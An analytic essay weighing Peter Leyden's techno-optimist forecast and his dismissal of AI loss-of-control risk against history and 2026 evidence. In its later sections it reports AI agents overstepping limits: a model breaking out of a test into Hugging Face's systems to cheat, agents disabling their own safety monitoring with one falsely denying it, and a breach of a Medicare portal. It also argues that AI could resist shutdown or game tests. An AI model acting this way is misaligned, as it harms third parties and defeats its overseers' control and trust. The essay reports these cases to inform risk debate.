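# Peter Leyden's techno-optimism and the case for AI risk

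## Peter Leyden and his forecast for 2025 to 2050

Peter Leyden is an American writer and speaker on technology who expects exceptional progress from 2025 to 2050, an era he calls the Great Progression. He is a techno-optimist, meaning he thinks that new technology, on balance, makes human life much better and that societies should pursue it. His forecast depends most on artificial intelligence, which some researchers think could end in catastrophe.

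Leyden began as a reporter on American daily newspapers, including some in the Deep South, and then worked in Asia, mostly for *Newsweek*. He was in China during the Tiananmen Square crisis. According to *Writing on The Great Progression & Much More*, from his company Reinvent Futures, he moved to San Francisco in the 1990s to join WIRED, the magazine that chronicled the early internet, and left as its managing editor in 1998 to write a book. He later worked at Global Business Network, a consultancy that helped companies plan by imagining possible futures. He now advises executives through Reinvent Futures and has given keynote talks about once a month for 25 years, according to *About Peter Leyden* on his website. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he hosted The AI Age Begins, a series of San Francisco events in 2023 and 2024 where engineers and founders discussed one question about AI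 at a time, including its risks one evening in 2023.

### Three technologies and an 80-year cycle

Leyden first published his forecast in September 2022, as a 10,000-word article for the online magazine Big Think, and relaunched it in March 2025 as a series of essays. The first essay, *What is The Great Progression* (2025), argues that AI, clean energy and bioengineering are all maturing at once. Leyden considers each a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity, changes most of the economy instead of one industry. He traces all three to breakthroughs about 15 years ago. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network that learned from examples, beat hand-coded programs at identifying images, and the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 gave biologists a cheap way to alter living things. The price of solar modules fell by 80% over the 2010s. New technologies tend to spread slowly until enough people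 see their use, and then very fast, and Leyden believes all three are now at that tipping point.

He treats AI as a special case. Steam engines multiplied human muscle, he argued in a May 2025 talk, *A call to innovators in Silicon Valley and beyond*, but until AI, any job that involved sensing, reasoning or deciding still needed a human brain. He also expects AI to spread faster than earlier inventions did. The car needed some 40 years of road building and oil drilling before it could remake American life, whereas the chips, networks and cloud storage behind AI already exist. "It's done," he told the audience, although data centers were still being built, and he had spoken to 1,300 people in that business the previous autumn. His example of what comes next is schools, where one teacher now faces 30 pupils and AI could give every child a private tutor. In time, he thinks, such changes could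 remake the economy, then society, and perhaps civilization, on the scale of the Enlightenment.

The second half of the forecast concerns the United States. In *America is going through its every-80-year reinvention* (2025), Leyden argues that the country has remade itself three times, starting around 1785, 1865 and 1945, and that a fourth round began in 2025. Each time, he says, the old systems decay for about 25 years, politics turns vicious, and then a boom of about 25 years follows as new technologies scale up. After the Civil War, the railways grew from under 30,000 miles of track to about 170,000 by 1890. The years after 1945 brought nuclear power, commercial aviation, the interstate highways and a top income tax rate of 90%.

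*Why America Reinvents Itself Every 80 Years* draws on three theories to explain the 80-year interval. Bill Strauss and Neil Howe argue that four types of generation recur in a fixed order, so the same mix of ages and temperaments returns every 80 years. The economist Carlota Perez describes technological revolutions that begin with a speculative frenzy, usually crash, and then reach a "Golden Age" in which the benefits spread, often with strong help from government. Nikolai Kondratiev, a Russian economist of the early Soviet period, found long waves of growth lasting 40 to 60 years.

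These theories fit together less well than Leyden suggests. Waves of 40 to 60 years do not produce an 80-year rhythm, and he gets a match only by pairing the first, second and fourth waves with his reinventions and skipping the third. He also uses only three of the five technological revolutions Perez counts. The generational theory has the right interval, but Strauss and Howe concluded that the Civil War cycle produced no "Hero" generation, the type Leyden associates with sacrifice for the common good. Three cases would be weak evidence for a law even if they fit perfectly. The cycle is a reminder that America has rebuilt its institutions before, but it gives little reason to expect the country to do so again on schedule.

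The earlier rounds were also violent. The interviewer Nikola Danaylov, who goes by the name Socrates, objected to Leyden in 2026 that every one of these American reinventions had involved bloodshed (Socrates, 2026, *The Great Progression*). Leyden's own essay puts the Civil War's dead at 750,000.

Harper, an imprint of HarperCollins, plans to publish Leyden's forecast as a book, *The Great Progression* (2027), on April 6, 2027. The full title adds the years 2025-2050 and the subtitle "How a Tech-Positive Majority Will Reinvent America and Build a World of Abundance". Leyden signed the contract in July 2025, when the release was planned for January. In June 2026 he wrote, in *The Great Progression Series is Going to Reboot*, that the 12 chapters were nearly ready for the copy editors. Until the book comes out, readers can consult only his essays, his talks and the publisher's description.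 The description presents the book as an antidote to "doom and gloom" and lists "rogue AI" first among the gloomy subjects.

### The debate over AI risk

People who fear an AI catastrophe may be worried about misuse or loss of control. In misuse, the AI does what its user wants, and the user wants to do great harm, such as designing a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. In loss of control, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. These risks need different defenses. A company can guard against misuse by screening its customers and training its model to refuse dangerous requests, but screening customers does nothing about a model pursuing a goal its makers never intended.

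Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. A good score doesn't guarantee good conduct in situations the training didn't cover. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, controls more resources and prevents others from changing its aims. So a capable AI might resist shutdown without any malice or fear of death, because it can achieve nothing once it is switched off. It might also behave well whenever it detects a test. These worries grow with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. They grow further with superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all of those tasks, and against which people might not get a second try.

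Skeptics reply that trained systems may never hold goals that firmly, and that developers will encounter small failures first and learn from them. The second point matters a great deal, because societies made cars and aircraft safer by learning from failures.

The labels in the debate can mislead a newcomer. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. AI safety is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI, and most people who do it do not think doom is certain. "Doomer" is an informal and often dismissive word for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause extinction or a comparable disaster. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement at the other end of the debate. It began online in 2022, and its supporters want people to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible.

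### "The Long Boom" and how it turned out

Leyden often cites his record as a reason to believe the new forecast. That record rests mainly on "The Long Boom", the WIRED cover story of July 1997, which he wrote with Peter Schwartz, the futurist who ran Global Business Network. The headline on the cover was a forecast of 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment. "The Long Boom" predicted that digital technology and open markets would together enrich nearly everyone, and a sidebar listed ten "scenario spoilers" that might prevent this.

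The sidebar has stayed in circulation longer than the article. It resurfaces on social media so often, and seems so prophetic, that fact-checkers investigated it. Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish 'Scary Accurate' Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* (2021) confirmed that the list is genuine. In *Revisiting the Long Boom*, the blogger Jason Kottke reprinted all ten items and marked seven as having come true. That count is generous, because several items include a condition that events did not meet.

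| Spoiler in 1997 | Kottke's tick | Outcome against the 1997 wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. China and the US enter a new cold war, close to a hot one | Yes | Largely: a bitter trade and military rivalry, but no fighting |
| 2. New technologies fail to raise productivity | No, but close | In part: US productivity growth sped up until about 2004, then slowed |
| 3. Russia becomes a kleptocracy or a nationalist threat to Europe | Yes | Yes, both |
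| 4. European integration halts, and east and west fail to reunite | Yes | In part: Britain left the EU, but eleven formerly communist countries joined |
| 5. Climate change disrupts food supplies, with high prices everywhere and some famines | Yes | In part: the climate warmed, without a food crisis on that scale |
| 6. Crime and terrorism make the world pull back in fear | Yes | In part: terrorism did after 2001, while crime in the US fell |
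| 7. Pollution causes a cancer surge that overwhelms health systems | No | No |
| 8. Energy prices soar and alternative sources fail to appear | No | Half: oil hit a record in 2008, but solar power became cheap |
| 9. A plague kills upward of 200 million people | Yes | Far below that: the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths from Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021 |
| 10. A social and cultural backlash stops progress dead | Yes | In part: the backlash came, and progress went on |

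Leyden goes further than Kottke. In the 2022 article he wrote that all ten had appeared in some form and that "they still did not stop the overarching story". He offers this as evidence that progress is robust. But if most of the ten were milder than the sidebar described, nobody knows whether the boom would have survived them at full strength. A pandemic that killed 200 million people, for example, would have been a harder test than Covid-19.

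Leyden's list of what the article got right, as Karpf quotes it in *The Curse of the Long Boom*, is mostly about scale. The internet grew from 25 million users to 4 billion, Apple went from near bankruptcy to a trillion-dollar valuation, the Dow Jones index rose from 5,000 to 30,000, and China lifted 800 million people out of extreme poverty. He conceded that he and Schwartz had expected more progress on climate change and a landing on Mars by 2020. By 2025 he had mostly dropped these concessions and wrote that the predicted boom in global growth "largely did" happen.

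On gadgets the article does hold up. Dunn (2022), in *The end of the Long Boom*, a retrospective for the *New Statesman*, credits it with placing the spread of videophones around 2005, and notes that it was too cautious about computer chips: Intel reached a billion transistors on a chip five years ahead of the article's date. On politics and society Dunn finds little to praise. Electric cars were to bring about the end of oil in 2008. Growth would make China more democratic, Britain would adopt the euro, and Russia would settle down and stop frightening the West. Dave Karpf, an academic who assigns the article to his students every semester, adds its forecasts of a new American "spirit of generosity" and a warm welcome for immigrants. (He also includes its prediction that a strong economy would close the federal deficit by about 2000, which is a little unfair, since the government did run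 surpluses from 1998 to 2001.)

The book version, which Leyden and Schwartz wrote with Joel Hyatt, forecast sustainable growth of 4% to 6% a year with low unemployment and no inflation, according to a review by Knowledge at Wharton, *mapping out the next 20 year boom*. Over the following two decades, the US economy grew by about 2% a year and the world economy by 3% to 4%, depending on the measure. Inflation stayed low for most of that time, but the growth forecast was wrong, and Leyden leaves it out of his later list of successes, which includes share prices and user counts.

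It is fair to judge Leyden's scenario as a prediction, because he also claims credit for its accuracy. Reinvent Futures says that the article was never a flat-out prediction, only a positive story about what was possible, but it also says on the same web page that the article "foretold" how the digital revolution would unfold and mostly got it right. A futurist whose critique The Good Men Project republished argues that planners write scenarios in sets of three or four precisely because the future may diverge, and that an author who publishes only one has made a forecast. The ten spoilers could have been the material for the missing scenarios, but as Karpf observes, the article hardly discusses them and contains nothing about how likely they were or what anyone might do to prevent them.

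Karpf's more serious charge is that Leyden adjusts his forecasts to fit events afterward and so learns nothing from them. Some later evidence supports this. Leyden's 2017 essays on California correctly predicted that Republicans would lose the 2018 midterms and that Donald Trump would lose in 2020. His 2022 article then declared that American politics had tipped toward progressivism, but Trump won again in 2024. Leyden's 2025 essays fit this into his forecast by saying that Trump is clearing away worn-out institutions so that others can build better ones. Leyden calls this kind of retelling a "positive reframe", and it can present almost any bad news as the early stage of something good. That is useful for morale, but if bad news can only confirm a forecast, the forecast is not much help in spotting danger.

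Karpf was writing in 2023, when Leyden had just begun to apply the positive reframe to AI, and Karpf disliked the result. He said he was not worried about an AI apocalypse; he expected a few large companies to drain the money out of journalism and fill the internet with rubbish. But he found an assumption in the 1997 article that is also relevant to the larger fear, which is that on balance nobody would use the new inventions for harm. The article's spoilers support his reading. They include war, plague, terrorism and pollution, but none involves a new technology that works as promised and is dangerous for that reason. Only the second spoiler is about the new technologies, and the worry there is that they will do too little.

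## Which AI dangers Leyden takes seriously

Leyden's fullest account of the dangers is an August 2023 essay, *The Actual Risks of Generative AI*. (Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images or computer code on request.) Leyden accepts that criminals or terrorists might use AI to kill enormous numbers of people. He sets aside, for decades at least, the possibility that AI systems could escape human control. He has since added some political dangers, but he does not seem to have revisited his view of these two risks.

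### The evening behind the essay

On July 27, 2023, Leyden hosted an event at Shack15, a club in San Francisco's Ferry Building, where a dozen speakers had five minutes each. At the end, about 250 guests raised their hands to show which of a dozen risks they thought most important and urgent. Leyden published no count, and he describes his summary of the result as quick and subjective. *The AI Age Begins series in Substack*, a later account by his company, Reinvent Futures, gives the attendance as 300, and the company's *Convening His Extraordinary Network as The AI Age Begins* gives the number of risks as ten.

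The guests came from a private list of startup founders, technology company employees, academics, activists, journalists and politicians. The sponsors were the software company Autodesk, the consultancies Slalom and Capgemini, and the law firm White & Case, whose senior policy counsel also spoke. Reinvent Futures told guests in its invitation, *What are the Actual Risks of Generative AI?*, to expect a discussion of actual risks, "not the hyped up fears about human extinction".

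One speaker, the entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, then told the audience that worry about superintelligence was "complete nonsense". Nobody argued the opposite in the essay or in the longer extracts that Leyden published two days later. Eli Chen, a cofounder of the AI oversight company Credo AI, came closest when he said that ChatGPT arrived before anyone had finished reverse-engineering neural networks to find out what concepts they had learned. He had worked on that problem.

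A show of hands at such an event is decent evidence of what well-connected people in Bay Area technology worried about that summer, but not of how likely any of the risks is. The question also combined importance with urgency, so a guest who feared an AI takeover in 2045 might not have raised a hand. Founders had more immediate worries. C.C. Gong, who ran a startup and had cofounded Cerebral Valley, one of the event's partner organizations, said that her peers were not thinking much about existential risk: "We're out here just trying to survive, honestly."

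The risk that most "freaked out" the guests, in Leyden's words, was human extinction caused by people. This result deserves more weight than the others because it went against the invitation.

### His ranking

Leyden gave his own opinion of each risk alongside the room's.

| Risk | Show of hands, July 2023 | Leyden's view, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| False outputs ("hallucinations") and bias | Not reported | Better training will largely fix both within a few years |
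| Privacy and copyright | Not reported | Governments will need to write new rules during the 2020s |
| Misinformation and damage to democracy | A problem for more than half the room | An enlarged version of social media's problems, on which societies are making progress |
| Job losses and inequality | Not at the top of the majority's list | Will "really bite first" and be among the hardest problems of the decade |
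| Attacks on countries, companies and individuals | The greatest concern for most | Shares the concern; expects governments and militaries to act early |
| Extinction through misuse | The most frightening risk | Shares the concern; expects governments and militaries to act early |
| AI "overlords" | A worry for relatively few | Decades away, if it ever comes |

Leyden was more worried about jobs than his guests were. He thought they had it "about right" on AI overlords, and added, "No need to waste many brain cells on that right now."

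### Two routes to extinction

Leyden's example of extinction through misuse came from De Kai, a pioneer of machine translation who is a professor in Berkeley and Hong Kong. De Kai argued that humanity has survived weapons of mass destruction only because they were confined to a handful of rich states, and that AI is removing that protection. He described disgruntled individuals buying parts at a hardware store and 3D-printing fleets of drones that could recognize a face or a voice and carry anything from bullets to engineered germs.

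The argument depends mostly on how many people own such a weapon. Suppose each owner has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. With ten owners, the chance that somebody uses one is about one in 100,000, but with ten million, somebody almost certainly will. De Kai thought that AI was also raising the chance for each owner, because despair, fear and polarization lead people to violence, and AI systems that decide what people see make all three worse.

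The argument is weakest on the hardware store, because a biological weapon requires materials, laboratory skill and a way to spread the germ, and AI may help less with these than with instructions. Brian Behlendorf, a veteran of open-source software, rejected the comparison with weapons that same evening. He said that AI resembled other information technology and that the right response to its harms was to "equalize access" to it. If De Kai is right, equal access is the danger, because the person with the drones would have AI too. Leyden reports both views without choosing between them.

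Leyden relied on Kaplan to address the danger of AI overlords. Kaplan, who cofounded Teknowledge, one of Silicon Valley's first AI companies, in 1981, told the audience, "There is no They." He argued that AI systems are tools with no desires or intentions, so they will never be interested in taking over.

Kaplan has since developed this argument in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026). He argues that AI cannot improve itself without limit, because nearly every process levels off. A programmer may cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth, but never below zero. He also argues that a superintelligent AI would have no goals except the ones people gave it, so it would wait for instructions. The browser example shows that a ceiling exists, but not that AI's ceiling is near human ability.

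The claim about goals is more important. Loss of control does not require an AI to have desires, although the claim is right, as far as anyone knows, that current systems don't long for freedom. A chess program doesn't wish to win, but it still takes its opponent's queen because it picks moves by their effect on the result. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser, can likewise pick a step because it helps finish the task, even if nobody wanted it. Kaplan accepts that this can happen and calls it a bug, but that name doesn't reduce the damage.

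His own example shows the difficulty. In 2026 OpenAI was testing a model's hacking ability, with the safeguards switched off and instructions to look for complex ways to attack. The model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find material that would help it cheat on the test. Kaplan stresses that the model then finished its assignment and reported the results. That is fair evidence against a secret wish to escape, but the model still broke into another company, without anyone asking it to, in pursuit of a goal that people had set. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and both companies fixed the flaws, so this was not a full loss of control, which would require a system that could also prevent people from stopping it.

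Kaplan also said in 2023 that generative AI already was artificial general intelligence (AGI) or was about to become it, and Leyden quoted this without objection. That claim is hard to reconcile with Leyden's timing. Kaplan can believe that AGI is here and harmless because he thinks machines will never want anything, however clever they get. Leyden cannot use that reason, since he allows that the danger may one day be real. He needs another reason to think that the step from AGI to uncontrollable superintelligence will take decades, and he gives none in the essay.

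Much of what Leyden says elsewhere suggests a shorter wait. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology. He told an audience in his home state that today's machines are "the dumbest they're ever going to be", according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *North Star Summit keynote speaker on the AI threshold already crossed* (2025). Even if he is right about the timing, two decades from 2023 is 2043, well inside the era of progress he forecasts.

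### How he describes the people who worry

In July 2023, a month before the essay on risks, Leyden called for a "positive reframe" of the new technology in *The Many, Many Positive Possibilities of Generative AI*. He wanted to interrupt the "negative screeds" he saw multiplying in the media. He granted that some concerns were reasonable and added that humans always find a reasonable way to deal with them. After describing what AI might do for work, schools, medicine and the climate, he asked why people weren't "jumping up and down with excitement". His company later described the series more bluntly, accusing governments and "new AI safety think tanks" of "drumming up fear".

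This describes the worriers' mood but leaves out their reasons. It also overstates the press's role. In May 2023, two months before Leyden's evening on risk, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of WIRED and one of Leyden's own speakers, gave a better explanation for the disagreement at the June event. He said that very smart people hold contradictory opinions about AI because its effects are so uncertain.

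The publisher's description of Leyden's book includes "rogue AI" among several gloomy subjects, along with climate collapse, polarized politics and a new cold war with China. Leyden regards climate change as real and urgent, so its inclusion here does not mean he thinks rogue AI is imaginary. A positive reframe suits some of these subjects better than others. A hopeful story might reduce polarization, which depends partly on what people believe about each other, but it would not affect whether an AI system pursues an aim its makers never intended.

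### What he has said since

In March 2024, Leyden held another evening on the subject at Shack15, again with about 250 guests and a dozen short talks. He explains in *The Case for Techno-Optimism Around AI* that he asked the speakers to make the case for optimism. The subtitle of his April 2, 2024 essay, listed in his index *The AI Age*, reports a "general consensus" that AI would bring much more good than harm. This agreement is not surprising, since the speakers had come to argue for one side. The sponsors this time included Google and Adobe, which both sell AI products. Guests also raised their hands to place themselves on a "Speedometer of Techno-Optimism", but Leyden's post about the event has a video of the vote and no figures. A reader commented on the post, asking him to do the same for techno-pessimism.

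By 2025 Leyden had turned his attention to politics. That August, he wrote in *America's next grand mission* that AI would make people more productive, more innovative "and more dangerous, too", but he did not develop the last point. He expected AI to disrupt office work soon, beginning with young graduates. He also raised a danger that was not part of the 2023 vote. He argued that China would almost certainly build AI that strengthened central control, and that once a surveillance state had absorbed such a system, changing course would be "extremely difficult". This is a serious fear of permanent harm. He used it as a reason for America to move quickly, but did not discuss whether doing so might make an accident more likely.

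In his May 2025 talk, Leyden correctly predicted that agents would be the next kind of AI. He told his listeners that within two years they would each have perhaps 25 agents to help with subjects they knew little about. But when the interviewer Socrates challenged Leyden in May 2026, Socrates brought up only the bloodshed of earlier reinventions, the myth of golden ages and the poor record of technology in schools, and not the danger that agents might disobey.

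Leyden does not appear to have published a probability of catastrophe. The closest he has come is in the 2023 essay, where he wrote that people will "almost certainly" manage AI's risks and that the odds of doing so in time are "high". He also does not seem to have answered the technical case for loss of control. His only reply has been Kaplan's remark about desires, but that case does not depend on desires.

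### His ranking and the evidence of 2026

Leyden's prediction about false outputs was roughly right. In November 2026 Google researchers published a test of 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some AI model had previously gotten wrong (Kelly et al., *Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when the researchers required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Most of the errors came from misreading images, so the test is only a rough guide to how often models invent facts.

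Rarer mistakes can also be harder to catch. Dazza Greenwood, who studies the use of AI in law, warned at the 2023 event that tired people would copy and paste whatever looked good enough. A tool that is right 97 times in 100 gives them more reason to do that.

His concern about attacks has held up better than anything else in the ranking. On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The conditions favored the attacker, because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

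De Kai had prices like $168 in mind. For now, the companies that own these models can screen customers and train the models to refuse. But in October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download were only six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). If that gap holds, a similarly capable tool could be available without such checks by about mid-2027.

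Defenders benefit from the same technology. Kaplan points out that an AI system that finds security flaws can probably fix them without taking much longer. Anthropic acted on this idea in April 2026 by restricting its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software first, a head start that is most useful to those who install the fixes.

The evidence on loss of control fits Leyden's optimism less well. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June, and the government did not hear about it until September (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). In two others, agents treated routine instructions as permission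 to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and that in most cases they had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

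None of these agents set out to rule anyone, and their makers could still switch them off, so the overlords Leyden discussed have not arrived. But the smaller failures that safety researchers had predicted, in which a system gets around its limits to complete a task, took about three years rather than decades. Kaplan still rejects the idea of a takeover. In October, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) quoted him calling it "complete and absolute nonsense". But he now treats agents differently from chatbots, which he compares to a dog that can bark but not bite, and he thinks cybersecurity deserves real concern.

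The best recent support for Leyden's calm comes from METR, an independent group that tests advanced AI systems. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". About two weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, Leyden's decades of safety depend on slow progress, but he forecasts rapid progress.

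## His argument that society will manage the dangers

Leyden's confidence comes from history. He opens his 2023 essay with a tribe around a campfire, arguing over whether warmth and cooked meat are worth the burns. Somebody wants to douse the flames and loses the vote. Leyden then replays the scene with electricity and the internet, and each time the people who would stop the new thing lose and everyone else learns to live with it. Written out in steps, the argument is:

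1. AI is a general-purpose technology, as fire, electricity and the internet were.
2. The risks of such technologies "can be, and always have been, mitigated over time".
3. The benefits are too large to give up.
4. So AI's risks "can be managed and almost certainly will be".

Most of Leyden's argument also depends on a premise he never states, that AI's harms will be visible early, small enough to recover from and slow enough to correct. A house fire meets these conditions because the neighbors can see it, most of the town survives, and the council has years to change the building rules.

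He repeated this argument in a 2025 Big Think interview, *Why the next 25 years will force humanity to reinvent itself*. He retold the electricity story and said that people no longer think of electricity as dangerous "because we have codes".

### Fire, electricity and the internet

The remark about codes is right, and it complicates the campfire story. New Yorkers kept using electricity, but making it safe also took a partial ban and a set of rules. In 1889 a lineman, John Feeks, died in the overhead wires above a crowded Manhattan street, and city workers later cut down unsafe wires, which left many streets dark. The first national electrical code followed in 1897, 15 years after Thomas Edison opened his power station in the city. Insurers helped write it because they were paying for the fires.

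People took far longer to manage the dangers of fire than Leyden suggests when he writes that they "soon figured out how to deal with all the risks". Londoners were still living in timber houses in 1666, when a fire destroyed about 13,000 houses and Parliament required brick or stone. The internet is his weakest example, because people are still working out how to manage its risks. In 2024, Americans reported $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI.

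His advice on AI law fits oddly with this history. Earl Comstock, the White & Case lawyer who spoke at the 2023 event, had worked for Congress on the 1996 telecommunications law, which shielded internet companies from liability for what their users posted. Comstock expected courts to apply centuries-old principles to AI and hold somebody responsible. Leyden thought this was a very bad way to set the terms for a new technology, because judges would be looking "in the rear-view mirror". He wanted Congress to protect developers of beneficial AI from liability instead. But his own case for calm also relies on the past, which includes insurers and courts making carelessness expensive.

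He also leaves out the technologies that went worst. In the Big Think interview, he lists fossil energy and industrial production among six inventions behind the modern world. Both are at least as general-purpose as the internet. He says people cannot keep using carbon energy as they have for 250 years "without destroying the planet", and he calls plastic pollution a disaster. Leyden expects solar power and biodegradable materials to fix the damage, and he may be right, but "over time" would then mean about 250 years.

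Leyden's claim about the benefits is mostly true, but it doesn't settle as much as he wants. In his campfire analogy, one side wants fire and the other wants to put it out, and nobody proposes keeping the fire but moving it away from the hut. Much of the argument over AI is about how fast to go, what to test first and who pays for accidents, and large benefits don't settle those questions. They are a reason not to delay, especially if AI can speed up medicine. But human extinction would leave no one to benefit from AI, whereas a town that loses a street to fire can still use fire afterward.

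In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analyzed 14 texts that AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. In 13 of them, the author acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a technical fix. The fourteenth, by the investor Marc Andreessen, acknowledged none. Leyden wrote none of these texts, but his essay follows a similar pattern and appeals to historical precedent, one of the justifications Pérez-Urbina lists. Leyden expects governments to write new rules on privacy and copyright, whereas the executives more often proposed more technology. The similarity doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to check whether he answered each risk. His only answer to the risk of AI overlords was that they were decades away.

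### Nuclear weapons and engineered germs

Brian Behlendorf's view that AI is information technology, not a weapon, is right about most of its uses. But people can use a general-purpose technology for almost anything, including designing a dangerous germ. It matters less whether AI resembles a bomb than whether it makes something equally destructive easier to get.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Leyden could fairly count that as a success. Governments achieved it largely by restricting the technology. They guard enriched uranium, inspect one another's reactors and have kept the number of nuclear powers to nine. They were also lucky. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. The record on germ weapons is worse. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them but secretly ran an enormous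 program.

Restriction works best when the dangerous thing is rare or difficult to make. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) considers dangers that are neither. His term "recipe for ruin" means a cheap, simple procedure that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. He knows of none today, but he thinks that people will probably discover one eventually and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. Experts may not foresee it. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Researchers have also accidentally made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, much deadlier, and later work made it lethal even to vaccinated mice.

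Nielsen has no detailed scenario for an AI catastrophe, and he admits that it is reasonable to want one. But he points out that any route to disaster people can describe today didn't take superhuman intelligence to find. He also makes an argument Leyden could use. Whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on existing defenses, since a germ that would devastate one population may do nothing to an immune one. People can therefore reduce the danger by developing the defense first, but Leyden's campfire story leaves out the question of order.

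Nielsen quotes a more careful version of Leyden's argument, made by the mathematician John von Neumann in 1955. Writing mainly about nuclear weapons and control of the climate, von Neumann said that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble". He called this the most hopeful answer and did not claim to have proved it. He also wrote that people had absorbed earlier upheavals by spreading over a larger area, but that the new technologies already affected the whole earth.

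### What a clean record can prove

Any society that looks back on its history will find that it survived every technology it developed, whether the risk of extinction was low or high. If the inhabitants of 1,000 planets each developed three technologies, and every technology had a 50% chance of wiping them out, the inhabitants of about 125 planets would survive all three. They could truthfully say that they had always coped, even though their odds had been terrible.

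This selection problem applies in full only to disasters that leave no witnesses. Lesser disasters do leave witnesses, so if inventions often came close to ending humanity, history should contain several that killed a large share of it. The nearest example may be the ocean-going ship, which carried European diseases to the Americas. By some estimates, about 90% of the people there died within roughly a century, and the claim that "we" coped with the ship leaves them out. Fire, electricity and the internet have done nothing comparable, which suggests that they never had the power to end humanity. Surviving them was therefore a weak test of whether society can manage a technology that does.

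A calculation shows how little a short record can prove. It is an illustration, not an argument Leyden makes. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised, starts by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and then adjusts for experience. After *n* successes and no failures, the chance that the next case fails is

1 / (*n* + 2)

Leyden's three technologies give a one in five (20%) chance that society will fail to manage the next one. Historians' lists of general-purpose technologies, which go back to the domestication of plants, include about two dozen. Twenty successes would lower the chance to one in 22, about 4.5%. Reaching 1% would take 98 successes.

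The 20% should not be read as the risk from AI. The rule assumes that every case has the same underlying chance of failure, that the outcomes are independent, and that failures would appear in the count, all of which are doubtful here. AI may be more or less dangerous than fire, people apply lessons from one technology to the next, and nobody would survive the worst failures to count them. The rule also starts from a pessimistic assumption, giving a new technology a 50% chance of failing before there is any experience with it. Another standard starting assumption, which puts more weight on very high and very low failure rates, gives 12.5% after three successes instead of 20%. Under either assumption, even twenty successes would not make the next one "almost certain". To support that claim, Leyden would have to explain why AI's dangers resemble the ones people have already handled.

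Deciding what AI resembles is partly a judgment about history. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that forecasts of AI's effects depend as much on contestable ideas about technological change as on technical knowledge. Leyden's essay is a good example, though their paper is not about him. Many gloomier forecasts are also examples, since people who expect AI to run out of control are extending a trend too. One of the paper's cautionary cases is the forecaster Theodore Modis, who fitted a standard growth curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. Internet use in the United States has reached about 92%.

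### Jobs and failing institutions

Leyden expects more and better work to follow the job losses, though he does not promise a painless transition. He uses farming as his model. Farmers, he writes, fell from 90% of the American workforce at the founding to 40% in 1900 and 1% today, yet unemployment in 2023 was near its lowest in 50 years.

The figures are reasonably accurate. The US Department of Agriculture's historical series lists 90% for 1790 and 38% for 1900, and its recent figure for jobs on farms is a little over 1%. The 1790 figure is an estimate, because the census did not ask about occupations until 1820, and some economic historians put the share in 1800 closer to three-quarters.

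The comparison is weaker on speed. Farming's share of the workforce fell by less than half a percentage point a year on average, so much of the change could happen as farmers' children chose other work. Leyden forecasts that AI will move much faster. It is also unclear where displaced workers would go. People who left farming moved into jobs that still needed a human brain, and by Leyden's own account AI removes that need. He answers that people will use the machines to take on harder problems, and that they never run out of problems. Problems probably won't run out, but it doesn't follow that employers will pay people to solve them.

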